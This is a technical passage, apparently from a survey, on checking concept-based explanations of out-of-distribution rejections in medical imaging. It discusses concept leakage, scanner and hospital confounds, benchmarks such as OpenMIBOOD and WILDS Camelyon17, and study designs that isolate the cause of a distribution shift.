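Measurement errors in concept readings are most likely on rejected images. An example is a reading of "low contrast" on an image whose real problem is a software artefact. Every method above has a part, here called the concept reader, that turns a network's activations into a score for each concept. Choi and colleagues use learned vectors for this, CAPS uses an SAE, and CONVAD uses a trained predictor. Developers fit the concept reader to familiar images and usually check it on familiar images too. The detector rejects images that look different from these, and the same difference may cause the concept reader to fail.

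Suppose a dermatology system explains a rejection with "no visible lesion border" when its concept reader gives the photograph a low border score. At the hospital that supplied its training data, the reader gives low scores to 90% of photographs without a visible border and 5% of photographs with a clear one. At a second hospital, which uses a different camera, those rates are 90% and 40%. If 10% of rejected photographs at each hospital lack a visible border, then 9% of rejected photographs at each hospital correctly get a low score. Another 4.5% get one wrongly at the first hospital and 36% at the second. The same on-screen explanation is therefore correct two-thirds of the time at the first hospital and one-fifth of the time at the second.

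A faulty reading undermines the difference claim, although, as with CONVAD's "hole" unit, the misnamed score may still have caused the rejection.

Concept predictions can also become significantly more uncertain, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* when they added random noise to bird photographs. On a bar chart, a border score that fell from 0.95 to 0.50 because of this uncertainty would look as if half the border were missing.

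### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information beyond whether the named concept is present. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a second network given only the two scores did this with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

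The first network had not been trained on odd and even numbers. Its scores leaked because they depend on an image's distance from the concept's boundary, which varies even among images that are all clearly not 4s. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied.

The same thing could happen with scanners. Suppose a "low contrast" unit scores about 0.10 on every image from scanner A and 0.14 on every image from scanner B. Both scores are too low to indicate low contrast, but a detector could use the difference to separate the scanners perfectly. Its explanation would then give low contrast as the reason for rejecting images with normal contrast.

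Mahinpei and colleagues also tested for leakage between concepts. They built a task that depended on three independent concepts and gave the model units for only two. The correct yes-or-no values of those two would allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because each unit also encoded information about the missing concept, which it could predict with an AUROC of about 0.75. A unit without leakage would score near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. For OOD explanations, it would make sense to also test whether a concept score can predict the scanner among images that people have given the same concept label.

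Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage but may not remove it, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts carried more information about the digits than expected. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage as the extra information that learned concepts carry about the task compared with the correct concept labels. A negative score indicates that the model learned the concepts poorly. On images from a new scanner, a model could both leak information and predict the concepts poorly. The two effects could partly cancel, so a leakage score near zero would be weak evidence that either problem is absent.

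### Concept directions that also encode the hospital

Concepts that often occur together are hard to separate inside a network. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions in a network trained on celebrity photographs, because both appear mostly on men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) traces the problem to analysing one concept at a time, which attributes whatever two concepts share to both of them. A concept the model never used can then look important.

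In medical data, a disease is often correlated with the hospital that supplied the images. Suppose most of the training slides with dead tissue (necrosis) came from a laboratory that stains its slides darkly. The learned "necrosis" vector might then be 0.8 parts necrosis and 0.6 parts dark stain. A dark slide without necrosis (necrosis 0, stain 1) would score 0.6, and a pale slide with necrosis (necrosis 1, stain −1) would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept reader would misclassify both slides, even though it could have done very well on slides from the original laboratory.

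Pathology provides the best measurements of how much hospital information could be mixed into concept readings. Its *foundation models* are large networks trained on many tissue images so that others can build task models on top of them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) fitted simple classifiers to the activations of ten such models on patches of five cancer types from five centres. The classifiers identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

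They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the activations, and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a ratio of 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch wrong for Phikon-v2, the closest neighbour of the wrongly predicted type came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

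A larger benchmark, PathoROB, confirmed the pattern. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics, all 20 foundation models had robustness deficits and allowed the hospital to be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy. One model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

PathoROB's robustness index compares neighbours of the same class from other centres with neighbours of a different class from the same centre, and its best possible value is 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, and reports that standardising stain colours and correcting activations together did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

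Further training helps more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven models to give matching activations for the same tissue under different scanners and stains. Their index values rose from 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. The study used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflates the result slightly. But the models also got better at matching tissue across scanners and stains not used in training.

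Two studies suggest that hospital information in a network often affects concept readings, though neither tested concept readers directly, and a network can contain such information without a reader using it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) trained slide classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between diagnosis and hospital, and found that hospital information reached the final predictions. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) examined SAE features of prostate tissue and found that information about the scanner was only partly separated from information about the patient's relapse. An SAE may therefore make site information easier to find, but it does not keep it out of the named concepts.

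Witte and colleagues' 8,141 matched pairs of images, acquired under two protocols, could be used to test without annotation whether the protocol affects concept scores. A score for something in the tissue, such as fused glands, should be the same for both images in a pair, so the average difference shows how much the change of protocol shifts the score. The test cannot show which of the two scores is right.

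### Names that do not fit

A concept reader can respond to the same thing everywhere and still be misnamed. For example, an SAE feature for chest X-rays might respond to the look of images taken with portable machines, but be named "pleural effusion" because its strongest examples all show fluid around the lungs. This could happen if most of those patients were too ill to leave their beds and so were imaged with portable machines. At a hospital that uses portable machines for many other patients, the feature would also activate on images without fluid, and its name would wrongly indicate effusion.

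The usual checks could miss this. *MedSAE* (2025) names chest X-ray features by showing MedGemma, a medical image-and-text model, the images that activate each feature most strongly. It then tests each name by having MedGemma use it to pick out the activating images from a balanced set. The name "pleural effusion" could easily pass, because the images that activate the feature at the original hospital tend to show fluid. Using a judge other than MedGemma for the test would also help.

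Many features may have no suitable name. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tried to name sampled features by the type of object they responded to, but left more than nine in ten unnamed.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) takes the safer approach of starting with annotations. Three pathologists had outlined growth patterns on each sample of prostate tissue, and the researchers trained the SAE so that small groups of features predicted what share of the pathologists had marked each pattern. This produced names for 69 of 2,048 features. But the features for comedonecrosis, in which the centre of a tumour gland dies, were mostly shared with those for cords of tumour cells, because the two patterns often occur together. An explanation that names one pattern could well reflect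 the other.

Concepts from image-text models, which score how well a picture matches a phrase, have similar problems. The phrase "blurred lesion border" could match any out-of-focus photograph, including one of a lesion with a sharp edge. This error won't show up in a training set where every photograph is in focus.

### Concept bottleneck models under a new stain

The most relevant clinical experiment is by He, Tang and colleagues, in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (MICCAI 2025). They trained concept bottleneck models to identify five types of white blood cell from 11 concepts, then ran them on two datasets with different stains and imaging devices. The table gives the percentage of cells that the models classified correctly. The results in the last two columns use four labelled images per class from the new dataset.

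| Network and new dataset | Original dataset | New dataset | New, with concepts adjusted | New, with network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Scirep | 99.71 | 84.10 | 84.25 | 88.01 |
| VGG16, RaabinWBC | 99.71 | 75.06 | 76.05 | 86.89 |
| ResNet34, Scirep | 99.77 | 80.29 | 81.72 | 90.59 |
| ResNet34, RaabinWBC | 99.77 | 37.35 | 54.99 | 75.71 |

These accuracies are for the cell type. He and colleagues report none for the concepts, so how far the concept readings deteriorated is unknown. But the final classifier takes only the concept scores as input and did not change, so for accuracy to fall from 99.77% to 37.35%, many cells must have had concept scores that led to the wrong cell type.

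Two of their examples show why this does not settle whether the reader failed. Cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, is mostly blue in the original images and pink in RaabinWBC. A changed score for cytoplasm colour could accurately describe the new stain, even though colour no longer helps to identify the cell. Monocytes had weak scores for "no granules", a concept that matters for recognising them. He and colleagues attribute these weak scores to changes in properties like brightness and resolution, which would make them reading errors. The classifier performs worse in both cases, but only the colour change would be a real difference to report to a clinician.

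The adjustment works on the concept scores alone. For each cell type, He and colleagues save the mean and standard deviation of every concept's score on the original validation images. They add the saved mean as one more value to the scores from the few new images and calculate the standard deviation of this small set. They flag the concept if this standard deviation is at least 1.1 times the saved one (1.4 times for skin images). If a concept is flagged for more than half of the cell types, they set its score to zero. They double the score of any other flagged concept that was usually present in the cell type it was flagged for.

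This rule detects scattered scores more readily than a uniform shift. If *N* new images all have the same score, at a distance δ from the old mean, the standard deviation of the set is δ√*N*/(*N* + 1). With four images that is 0.4δ, so the rule flags the concept only if δ is at least 2.75 times the original standard deviation. With eight images, δ must be at least 3.5 times the original standard deviation. Collecting more images therefore makes a uniform shift harder to detect. A conference reviewer of He and colleagues' paper raised the general problem that some shifts may not increase the variance.

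The adjustment recovered 18 percentage points in the worst case and very little in the other three. Fine-tuning recovered more, but cut the ResNet34 model's accuracy on its original images to 62.96% when the new data came from RaabinWBC. On photographs of skin disease, where the new dataset had more varied skin tones and rarer conditions, the adjustment raised the VGG16 model's accuracy from 65.72% to 70.28%.

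None of this shows that the concept readings became correct. Setting cytoplasm colour to zero stops the classifier from relying on that score, which can improve the diagnosis without making the concept reader more accurate. The evidence offered for better explanations is a set of heatmaps that focus more on the cell after the adjustment. One reviewer recommended rejection partly because the concept explanations were still unreliable, and another suspected leakage because the concept reader and classifier were trained together. He and colleagues replied that correcting concepts by hand improved accuracy on both skin datasets, the only pair in which both datasets have concept labels. With those labels, they could also have reported concept accuracy before and after the shift, which would have been more useful here.

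### Auditing the readings with ConceptSMILE

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, test concept readings by hiding parts of an image. They used 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and scored three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One set of scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and another from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text.

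They divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions of it with different regions blacked out. They recorded how much each concept score changed, then trained a simpler model to predict the change from which regions were hidden, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The simpler model shows which regions matter most to each score. It explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% in Qwen's.

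Concept scores can be predictable even when they come from the wrong image regions. When Mollapour and colleagues compared the regions marked as important with the clinically relevant ones, MedSAM's AUROC for blood vessels was between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on the dataset and the weighting. For lesions it was between 0.18 and 0.41, below chance in every case, although the paper describes these results as "more variable". An AUROC below chance means that the method tended to rank irrelevant regions above relevant ones, so it would have misled a clinician about where the lesion reading came from.

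The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between how heavily the masking affected a concept's region and how much the concept's score changed. On this measure, Qwen did better than MedSAM for blood vessels, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets. MedSAM's correlations were between 0.13 and 0.50, and none was statistically significant. The measure tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image, so it cannot show whether an OOD detector used the concept.

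Mollapour and colleagues also stamped a date or an NHS logo on the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, with 1 meaning complete overlap. MedSAM's optic disc explanations scored at least 0.96 with the date. Its blood vessel explanations scored only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo, although a logo hides very little and changes no vessels. This matters for rejections because images from different hospitals often differ in their text and logos.

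The test closest to a scanner change used a single photograph, with its contrast set to between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original. The simpler model usually remained informative for vessels and lesions, but for the optic disc it sometimes predicted the changes worse than a constant guess. One photograph is too few to generalise from, and nobody checked whether the concept scores were still correct. Blacked-out regions are also unlike anything a camera would produce, so masking may take the images outside the range both models were trained on.

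### Checking the reader at each held-out site

The direct check is to compare the reader's scores with human annotations of the same concepts on a sample of images from each held-out site. The annotators need a written definition of each concept and should not see the scores or the detector's decisions. Several people should label each image, because experts disagree about many of these concepts. The sample should include both accepted and rejected images, since a reader can work well on accepted images but fail on the rejected ones, which are the images that need an explanation.

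Zafeiriou and colleagues come close to testing this. Without retraining, their features detected cribriform glands, a sieve-like growth pattern, with an AUROC of 0.849 in biopsies from an external hospital. On 101 previously unused tissue samples, the features detected the most aggressive growth category with AUROCs of 0.846 to 0.919, depending on the pathologist. The second test combined three named patterns into one, so it is weaker evidence that each name is accurate.

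The report should include calibration as well as AUROC. If scanner B lowers every border score by 0.2, the ranking of B's images does not change, so the AUROC within that site stays the same, but a chart that compares each image with the training average will show weaker borders throughout. Detecting this requires checking calibration. Of the images to which the reader gives a 0.8 probability of having a border, about 80% should have one. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a study that found such calibration shifts when the same slides went through different scanners, even though the AUROC stayed largely stable. The paper's own training method made several models more robust to differences between hospitals but worsened their calibration.

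Concept vectors and SAE features give raw scores. Developers can fit a conversion from these scores to probabilities on in-distribution validation images, then leave it unchanged when they test on images from the new site.

The audit need not be large, but rare concepts require planning. In the dermatology example, 100 rejected photographs from the second hospital would include about 90 with a clear border. If the reader is right about 54 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 50% to 70%, which is easily narrow enough to reveal the problem with the new camera. Only about ten photographs would lack a clear border, and if the reader is right about nine of those, its accuracy could still be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Annotators would need to find more photographs without a clear border before anyone could trust the accuracy estimate for that group.

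If a concept fails the audit at one site, the system should stop using it in explanations there. Developers might instead recalibrate the reader on the annotated images, but they would then need a new sample from that site to test it. If a reader passes, its output can support the claim that an image lacks a border, but not that the missing border caused the rejection.

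## Held-out sites and protocols as a record of what changed

Even if the concept reader passes its audit and correctly scores mammograms from scanner B as low in contrast, low contrast may not be what separates B's images from the training data. A held-out scanner, protocol or hospital helps here because people have information about its images, such as the machine and settings used, that doesn't come from the detector or the concept reader. How much this information can confirm depends on what else changed at the same time.

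In the invented example, the detector rejects 5% of images from scanner A and 40% of those from scanner B. Suppose one hospital owns both machines and assigns each woman to one at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance. If B's women had gone to A, the detector would have rejected about 50 of their 1,000 images instead of 400. The scanner therefore caused at least 350 of the 400 rejections. Suppose a method attributes 200 of the 400 to contrast, sharpness or something else a scanner can change, and the other 200 to breast density or the shape of a mass. At least 150 of its explanations then miss the cause.

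If scanner B belongs to a hospital in another city, the detector still rejects 350 more images than expected, but the women and the number of cancers may also differ. An explanation that names breast density could now be right, and the count no longer rules out any explanation.

Even the coin toss shows only that the scanner was responsible, and switching scanners changes several things at once. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) shows breast cancer tissue from two Hamamatsu slide scanners, whose images differ in colour and depth of field. Confirming that contrast also changed requires measuring it in images from both scanners.

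### What image headers contain

Most hospital scanners save images in the DICOM format, whose header has fields for the manufacturer, model, serial number, software version and protocol name. MRI headers also include the field strength and pulse timings, and X-ray headers include the tube voltage. Headers usually include the patient's age and sex too, unless someone has removed them and the serial number to protect privacy.

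Castro and colleagues recommend collecting all of this, plus facts that no header contains: how the hospital selected its subjects, whether anyone filtered the images for quality, and who labelled them and under what policy. The quality filter is easy to overlook. If the training hospital threw out its low-contrast scans and the second hospital kept them, the two sets of images will differ in contrast even if both hospitals use the same scanner with the same settings.

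Headers also omit many of the features used in concept explanations. DICOM has a field for text burned into the image, but it concerns text that could identify the patient, so it doesn't reliably indicate an "L" in the corner. No standard field records a metal clip or surgical smoke, so people have to look for such features in the images.

An image's header can also help to remove differences between images. Some of the slide scanners that Aubreville and colleagues used store a colour profile with each image, so they could convert those images to a standard colour space, but significant colour differences remained. Finding the same colour space in two headers is therefore poor evidence that the images' colours match.

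### Scanner changes at one hospital

OpenMIBOOD, a set of medical benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues, gives the broadest view of how detectors respond to known changes. It combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks, for tumour tissue, keyhole surgery and brain MRI, and tests 24 detection methods that need no retraining of the task model. Each benchmark compares familiar images first with images of the same classes under a covariate shift, then with images whose content also differs, and finally with images from another medical field or part of the body.

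The cleanest scanner change is in the tissue benchmark, which uses images from MIDOG, a competition to find dividing cells. Aubreville and colleagues took 300 breast cancer cases from the archive of one Dutch hospital, UMC Utrecht, where all the slides were routinely stained. They assigned cases to scanners at random, like the coin toss in the example, and the number of dividing cells was distributed similarly across scanners. A pathologist chose the region to examine on scans from the hospital's usual machine, so the look of a new scanner could not influence the choice. A second expert classified the cells without seeing the first expert's labels, and a third settled disagreements.

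Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue in small crops from one scanner's 50 cases. They used crops from two other scanners (domains 1b and 1c) as the covariate shift. The table gives AUROCs for these domains and for the changes in the other two benchmarks.

| Detector | Scanner 1b | Scanner 1c | Siemens Vision MRI | T2-weighted MRI | Medium smoke | Heavy smoke |
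|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.457 | 0.844 |
| ViM | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.569 | 0.603 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.383 | 0.738 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.567 | 0.592 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.240 | 0.441 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.194 | 0.238 | 0.403 |

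ViM combines unusual directions in the activations with the classifier's outputs, and the nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to one of the closest training images. On the two tissue scanners, the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect, while the other 23 methods scored between 0.48 and 0.63. To catch 95% of the crops from a new scanner, each of those 23 would have to reject about 85% or more of the familiar crops.

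(The paper defines that last measure the other way round, with a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images. But its values are whole multiples of 1/251, and there were 251 familiar test crops, so they must be the share of familiar crops rejected.)

Those 251 crops come from only five slides. Crops from one slide share a patient and a stain, so the AUROCs are less certain than you might expect from the roughly 3,000 crops from each new scanner.

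The successful detector measures distances at many layers of the network and weights them using validation images that include unfamiliar ones, which gives it an advantage. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may mislead. Its AUROCs were only 0.715 and 0.738 on two MIDOG domains that came from the familiar scanner and hospital but contained other tumour types, compared with 0.990 on a domain where the tumour, species, scanner and institution all changed. The researchers conclude that the detector relies heavily on covariate shifts, which tend to affect the early layers, where networks represent edges and colours.

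These domains are useful for testing explanations because in some only the scanner changed and in others only the tumour type did. If a method gave "unusual colour" as the reason for rejection equally often in both, its explanations would be suspect. They could still be right, because one of the tumour types is melanoma, which often contains dark pigment, so someone would have to measure the colours.

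Researchers can get more out of the same images by changing which scanner they hold out. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) does this with 150 of the Utrecht cases, 50 from each of three scanners. It trains on two scanners and tests on the third, holding out each scanner in turn, and sets the decision threshold using only images from the training scanners. The same rotation between two scanners, A and B, can be used to check an explanation. If "low contrast" is the right reason for rejecting B's images after training on A's, then the reason for rejecting A's images after training on B's should be "high contrast", and a method that gives "low contrast" both times fails the check.

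The same study has a safeguard for methods that need some images from the new scanner, such as the concept learning of Choi and colleagues. It splits the new scanner's images in half, fits the method on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves. This would prevent an explanation from being tested on an image that helped to produce its concepts. Testing how well the method works on a scanner whose images were not used to fit it would still require a third scanner.

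### A withheld MRI scanner and a smoky operation

The brain benchmark uses OASIS-3, a long-running collection of scans from people with normal cognition or Alzheimer's disease. Gutbrod and colleagues trained on T1-weighted scans and withheld every scan whose header showed it came from a Siemens Vision, one of eight machines. Several detectors detected this change much more easily than the change of slide scanner, with AUROCs above 0.9, but maximum softmax probability stayed near chance.

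The researchers also found from the headers that the Vision images were oriented differently from the rest, so they realigned them. Otherwise, a detector could have scored perfectly by responding only to orientation, and an explanation that mentioned contrast would have looked correct to anyone who knew only that the scanner had changed. It is still unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the scanner, because the paper doesn't say that people were randomly assigned to scanners.

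OASIS-3 has T2-weighted scans of the same people, which can be used to test a change of protocol. Fluid is dark in T1-weighted images and bright in T2-weighted ones, so the scans look clearly different even though the anatomy is the same. Four of the six activation-only detectors separated the two types perfectly. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.194, which means the classifier was usually more confident on the T2-weighted scans than on the T1-weighted scans it was trained for. With that detector, the T2 appearance makes rejection less likely on average, so it would be an odd explanation for a rejection.

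The surgery benchmark, PhaKIR, comes closer to recording a concept directly. People labeled frames from gallbladder operations as having no smoke, medium smoke that left the instrument clearly visible, or heavy smoke that did not. An explanation that attributes a rejection to smoke can be checked against that frame's label, which a scanner's name does not allow.

The AUROCs are harder to interpret, probably because of how the researchers divided the videos. The smoke-free test frames all come from Video 01, which was held out of training. The smoky test frames come from that video and the four training videos. A smoky frame may therefore show organs and lighting from the training data, while a clear frame shows a new patient. This would explain why several detectors scored medium smoke as *more* familiar than no smoke, with AUROCs as low as 0.22.

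Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke often drifts through the background, away from the instruments that the classifier relies on. That could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one so far below it. Comparing smoky and clear frames from the same operation would be fairer, although smoke comes from cauterising tissue, so the instruments in use might still differ. (The paper's text also says that the Residual method, a component of ViM, copes well with medium smoke and that ViM does not. Its table gives the opposite, 0.391 for Residual and 0.636 for ViM.)

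### Why a new hospital is a weak record

Castro and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out what a new site can change. In these diagrams, *X* is the image, *Y* is the label and *Z* is the patient's true anatomy. They add *D*, an indicator of where the data came from, and draw an arrow from *D* to everything the site changes directly. They distinguish five kinds of shift, illustrated here with a second mammography clinic.

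| Shift | What depends on the site | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(*Z*) | Younger women with denser breasts |
| Prevalence | P(*Y*) | More cancers, because other clinics refer patients |
| Manifestation | P(*Z*\|*Y*) | Cancers found later, so they are larger |
| Acquisition | P(*X*\|*Z*) | Another scanner or protocol |
| Annotation | P(*Y*\|*X*) | A different labelling policy |

Which of these apply depends on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease causes the image, and the probabilities at site *D* are

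P_D(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = P_D(*Y*) × P_D(*Z*|*Y*) × P_D(*X*|*Z*)

If the image changed, a radiologist's outline on it would change too. The image therefore causes the label in this case, and the joint probability is P_D(*Z*) × P_D(*X*|*Z*) × P_D(*Y*|*X*).

When labels come from biopsy, a new hospital can alter all three factors, and each affects which images the detector receives. A random choice between two scanners at one hospital alters only P(*X*|*Z*). Annotation shift, a change in labelling policy, cannot cause a rejection because the detector never receives the labels, but it can make the task model look wrong and so make the error claim appear true.

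Several of these shifts can also produce the same concept reading. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so images from a clinic with younger patients may show less contrast between a mass and its surroundings. Different scanner processing may have the same effect. Castro and colleagues describe a similar case with brain tumours, in which clinics with 1.5 T scanners and patients of other ages use a model trained on high-resolution 3 T scans of mostly older patients. Headers would show that both the field strength and the ages had changed, but not which change a detector had responded to.

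The best-known hospital split has the same weakness. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, includes a version of Camelyon17, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. It has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 patches labelled by whether they contain tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth is for validation and the fifth is for testing. Classifiers that averaged 93.2% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals averaged 70.3% on patches from the test hospital.

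Half the patches in each group contain tumour, so disease frequency cannot explain a difference between hospitals. The patients, tissue preparation, staining and scanning can still differ. *WILDS* names staining as the main source of variation, based on earlier work in which imitating other stains during training closed the accuracy gap. That is decent evidence about what affects the classifier, but a detector that uses other layers of the network could respond to something else.

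Another experiment in *WILDS* moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. The drop in accuracy at that hospital therefore can't be due only to harder tissue. But the added slide reflected the hospital's stain, scanner and tissue preparation together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

The split has two limitations as a test of explanations. The test set has 85,054 patches but only ten slides, so readers could mistake the traits of a few unusual patients for a property of the hospital. The designers also chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, which makes the test easy. An explanation method that does well on it could do much worse when the change of hospital is subtler.

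### Identifying the shift from a batch of images

If several things change at once at a new hospital, it would help to know which types of shift are present. Roschewitz and colleagues' method does part of this without labels from the new site. It compares a batch of new images with a reference set of up to about 2,000 images on which the task model is known to work.

1. **Output test.** For each class, the method compares the task model's predicted probabilities in the two sets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
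2. **Feature test.** A second network, trained without labels, turns each image into a list of features, which the method reduces to 32 numbers. It then calculates the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between them. Similarity falls with distance, so the result is large when the two sets occupy different regions. Shuffling the images between the sets many times shows how large a value chance could produce.
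3. **Prevalence estimate.** If either test finds a shift, the method estimates how common each class is in the new batch. It looks for class weights that, once undone, bring the model's average predictions back to the class frequencies of the reference set.
4. **Resampling.** The method redraws the reference set to match. If the estimate is that 30% of the new patients have pneumonia, 30% of the redrawn reference images will show pneumonia too.
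5. **Second test.** The method repeats the feature test. If the difference has gone, it reports prevalence shift. If the difference remains, there must be a covariate shift, and the output test decides whether there is a prevalence shift as well. The verdict is "mixed" if the outputs differed before resampling and no longer do, and "covariate" otherwise.

With four classes, the first round has five tests, so each needs a *p*-value below 0.01 to keep the overall rate of false alarms near 5%.

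Output tests and feature tests detect different shifts. On mammograms from 250 examinations, the output test detected only about 25% of scanner shifts, while feature tests with trained networks detected at least 80%. This fits the OpenMIBOOD results, in which maximum softmax probability barely responded to a new scanner. Tests on the task model's own features often missed a change in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, but tests on features from networks trained without labels detected it more reliably.

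Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts of known type by changing the mix of images in a batch, and repeated each test 200 times. With 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms), the method correctly identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time on average. For mixed shifts, the average was 85% with 1,000 images. When scanner and prevalence shifts occurred together, the method identified them correctly 77% of the time in chest X-rays, 79% in mammograms and 100% in retinal photographs.

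The perfect retinal score comes from the least controlled data. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three collections from India, France and the United States, some of which include photographs taken with phones. They count a change in the mix of collections as an acquisition shift, but it also changes the patient population. The chest X-rays came from two scanners and the mammograms from six, so their lower scores are a better guide to performance under a real change of scanner.

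Mixed shifts are hard to identify because the prevalence estimate in the third step assumes that each disease looks the same in both sets. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look slightly cloudy, the task model will predict pneumonia more often, and the estimated prevalence will rise even if pneumonia is no more common. Resampling may then remove the difference in outputs, so that the method classifies a pure scanner change as mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence and scanner changes can affect the outputs in similar ways.

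(Their formula for the class weights also has a slip. It defines each weight as the reference frequency divided by the new one, but the later steps only work with the ratio the other way up.)

The method cannot separate population shift from acquisition shift. It labels both a batch with more women and a batch from another scanner as "covariate", so that label would be equally consistent with an explanation of "low contrast" or "denser breasts". Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding header data such as age and sex, but warn that this would only detect changes in recorded variables.

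It also judges batches, while an explanation concerns one image. If scanner B's share of the incoming mammograms rises from 40% to 80%, the method may well report a covariate shift, although every image in the batch comes from a scanner already in the reference set. A single mammogram with a pacemaker in the frame would leave the batch statistics almost unchanged, but it could be right to reject that image. In their survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) make the same distinction between drift, which calls for action on the model, such as retraining, and outliers, which can appear even when the population has not changed.

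A batch result can still cast doubt on a pattern of explanations. If rejections have doubled in a month and most are attributed to low contrast, but the method finds only a prevalence shift in 1,000 images, someone should measure the contrast before calling the scanner engineer.

### Which designs isolate one cause

The designs below run from the strongest record to the weakest.

| Design | Example | What else can differ |
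|---|---|---|
| Same specimen or patient imaged twice | SCORPION: 480 tissue regions, five scanners | Small alignment errors |
| Scanner change within a hospital, random assignment | MIDOG: breast cancer cases from Utrecht | Chance differences between patients |
| Scanner change within a hospital, ordinary use | PadChest: chest X-rays from two scanners | Which patients go to which scanner |
| Matched samples from several hospitals | Camelyon tiles of the same tissue class | Patients, staining and preparation |
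| Unmatched hospitals | The three retinal collections | Almost everything |

Imaging the same tissue on several scanners can reveal differences that are hard to see when all the images are pooled. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) put 48 tissue slides through five scanners, aligned the images and cut out ten matching regions from each slide. When they plotted colour statistics for all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that their differences could seem unimportant. After they subtracted the values for the same region on a reference scanner, four of the five scanners separated clearly by colour, and all five separated in a network's features.

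Suppose contrast varies between tissue regions with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a new scanner lowers it by 4. If the values are normally distributed, contrast separates the two scanners with an AUROC of only 0.61, because it varies far more between regions than between scanners. But if the same regions are scanned on both machines, and the drop varies by only about 1 unit from region to region, almost every region will show lower contrast on the new scanner.

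The change of scanner may have raised a detector's score for nearly every image by a small amount, which would be consistent with the AUROCs of about 0.6 for MIDOG's new scanners. OpenMIBOOD compares groups of different patients, so its results can't show whether this happened. But the hospital's usual scanner also digitised every MIDOG slide, so researchers with access to those scans could compare the scores of the two images of each slide.

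Paired scans of the same region also identify which rejections were due to the scanner, whereas random assignment gives only a minimum number, such as 350 of 400. If the detector rejects a region on scanner B and accepts it on scanner A, the tissue cannot account for the difference, so an explanation that names only a feature of the tissue has missed what changed the decision.

Some paired sets narrow the cause further. PLISM, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses to study robustness, has consecutive slices of tissue from 46 organs under 13 staining conditions, each digitised on seven scanners. With these 91 versions of nearly the same tissue, a researcher can change the stain while keeping the scanner, or the reverse. "Dark stain" should become a more common reason for rejection when the stain gets darker, and should not appear merely because the slide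 was scanned on a different machine. Each stain needs its own slice, so comparisons between stains use neighbouring tissue, not exactly the same cells.

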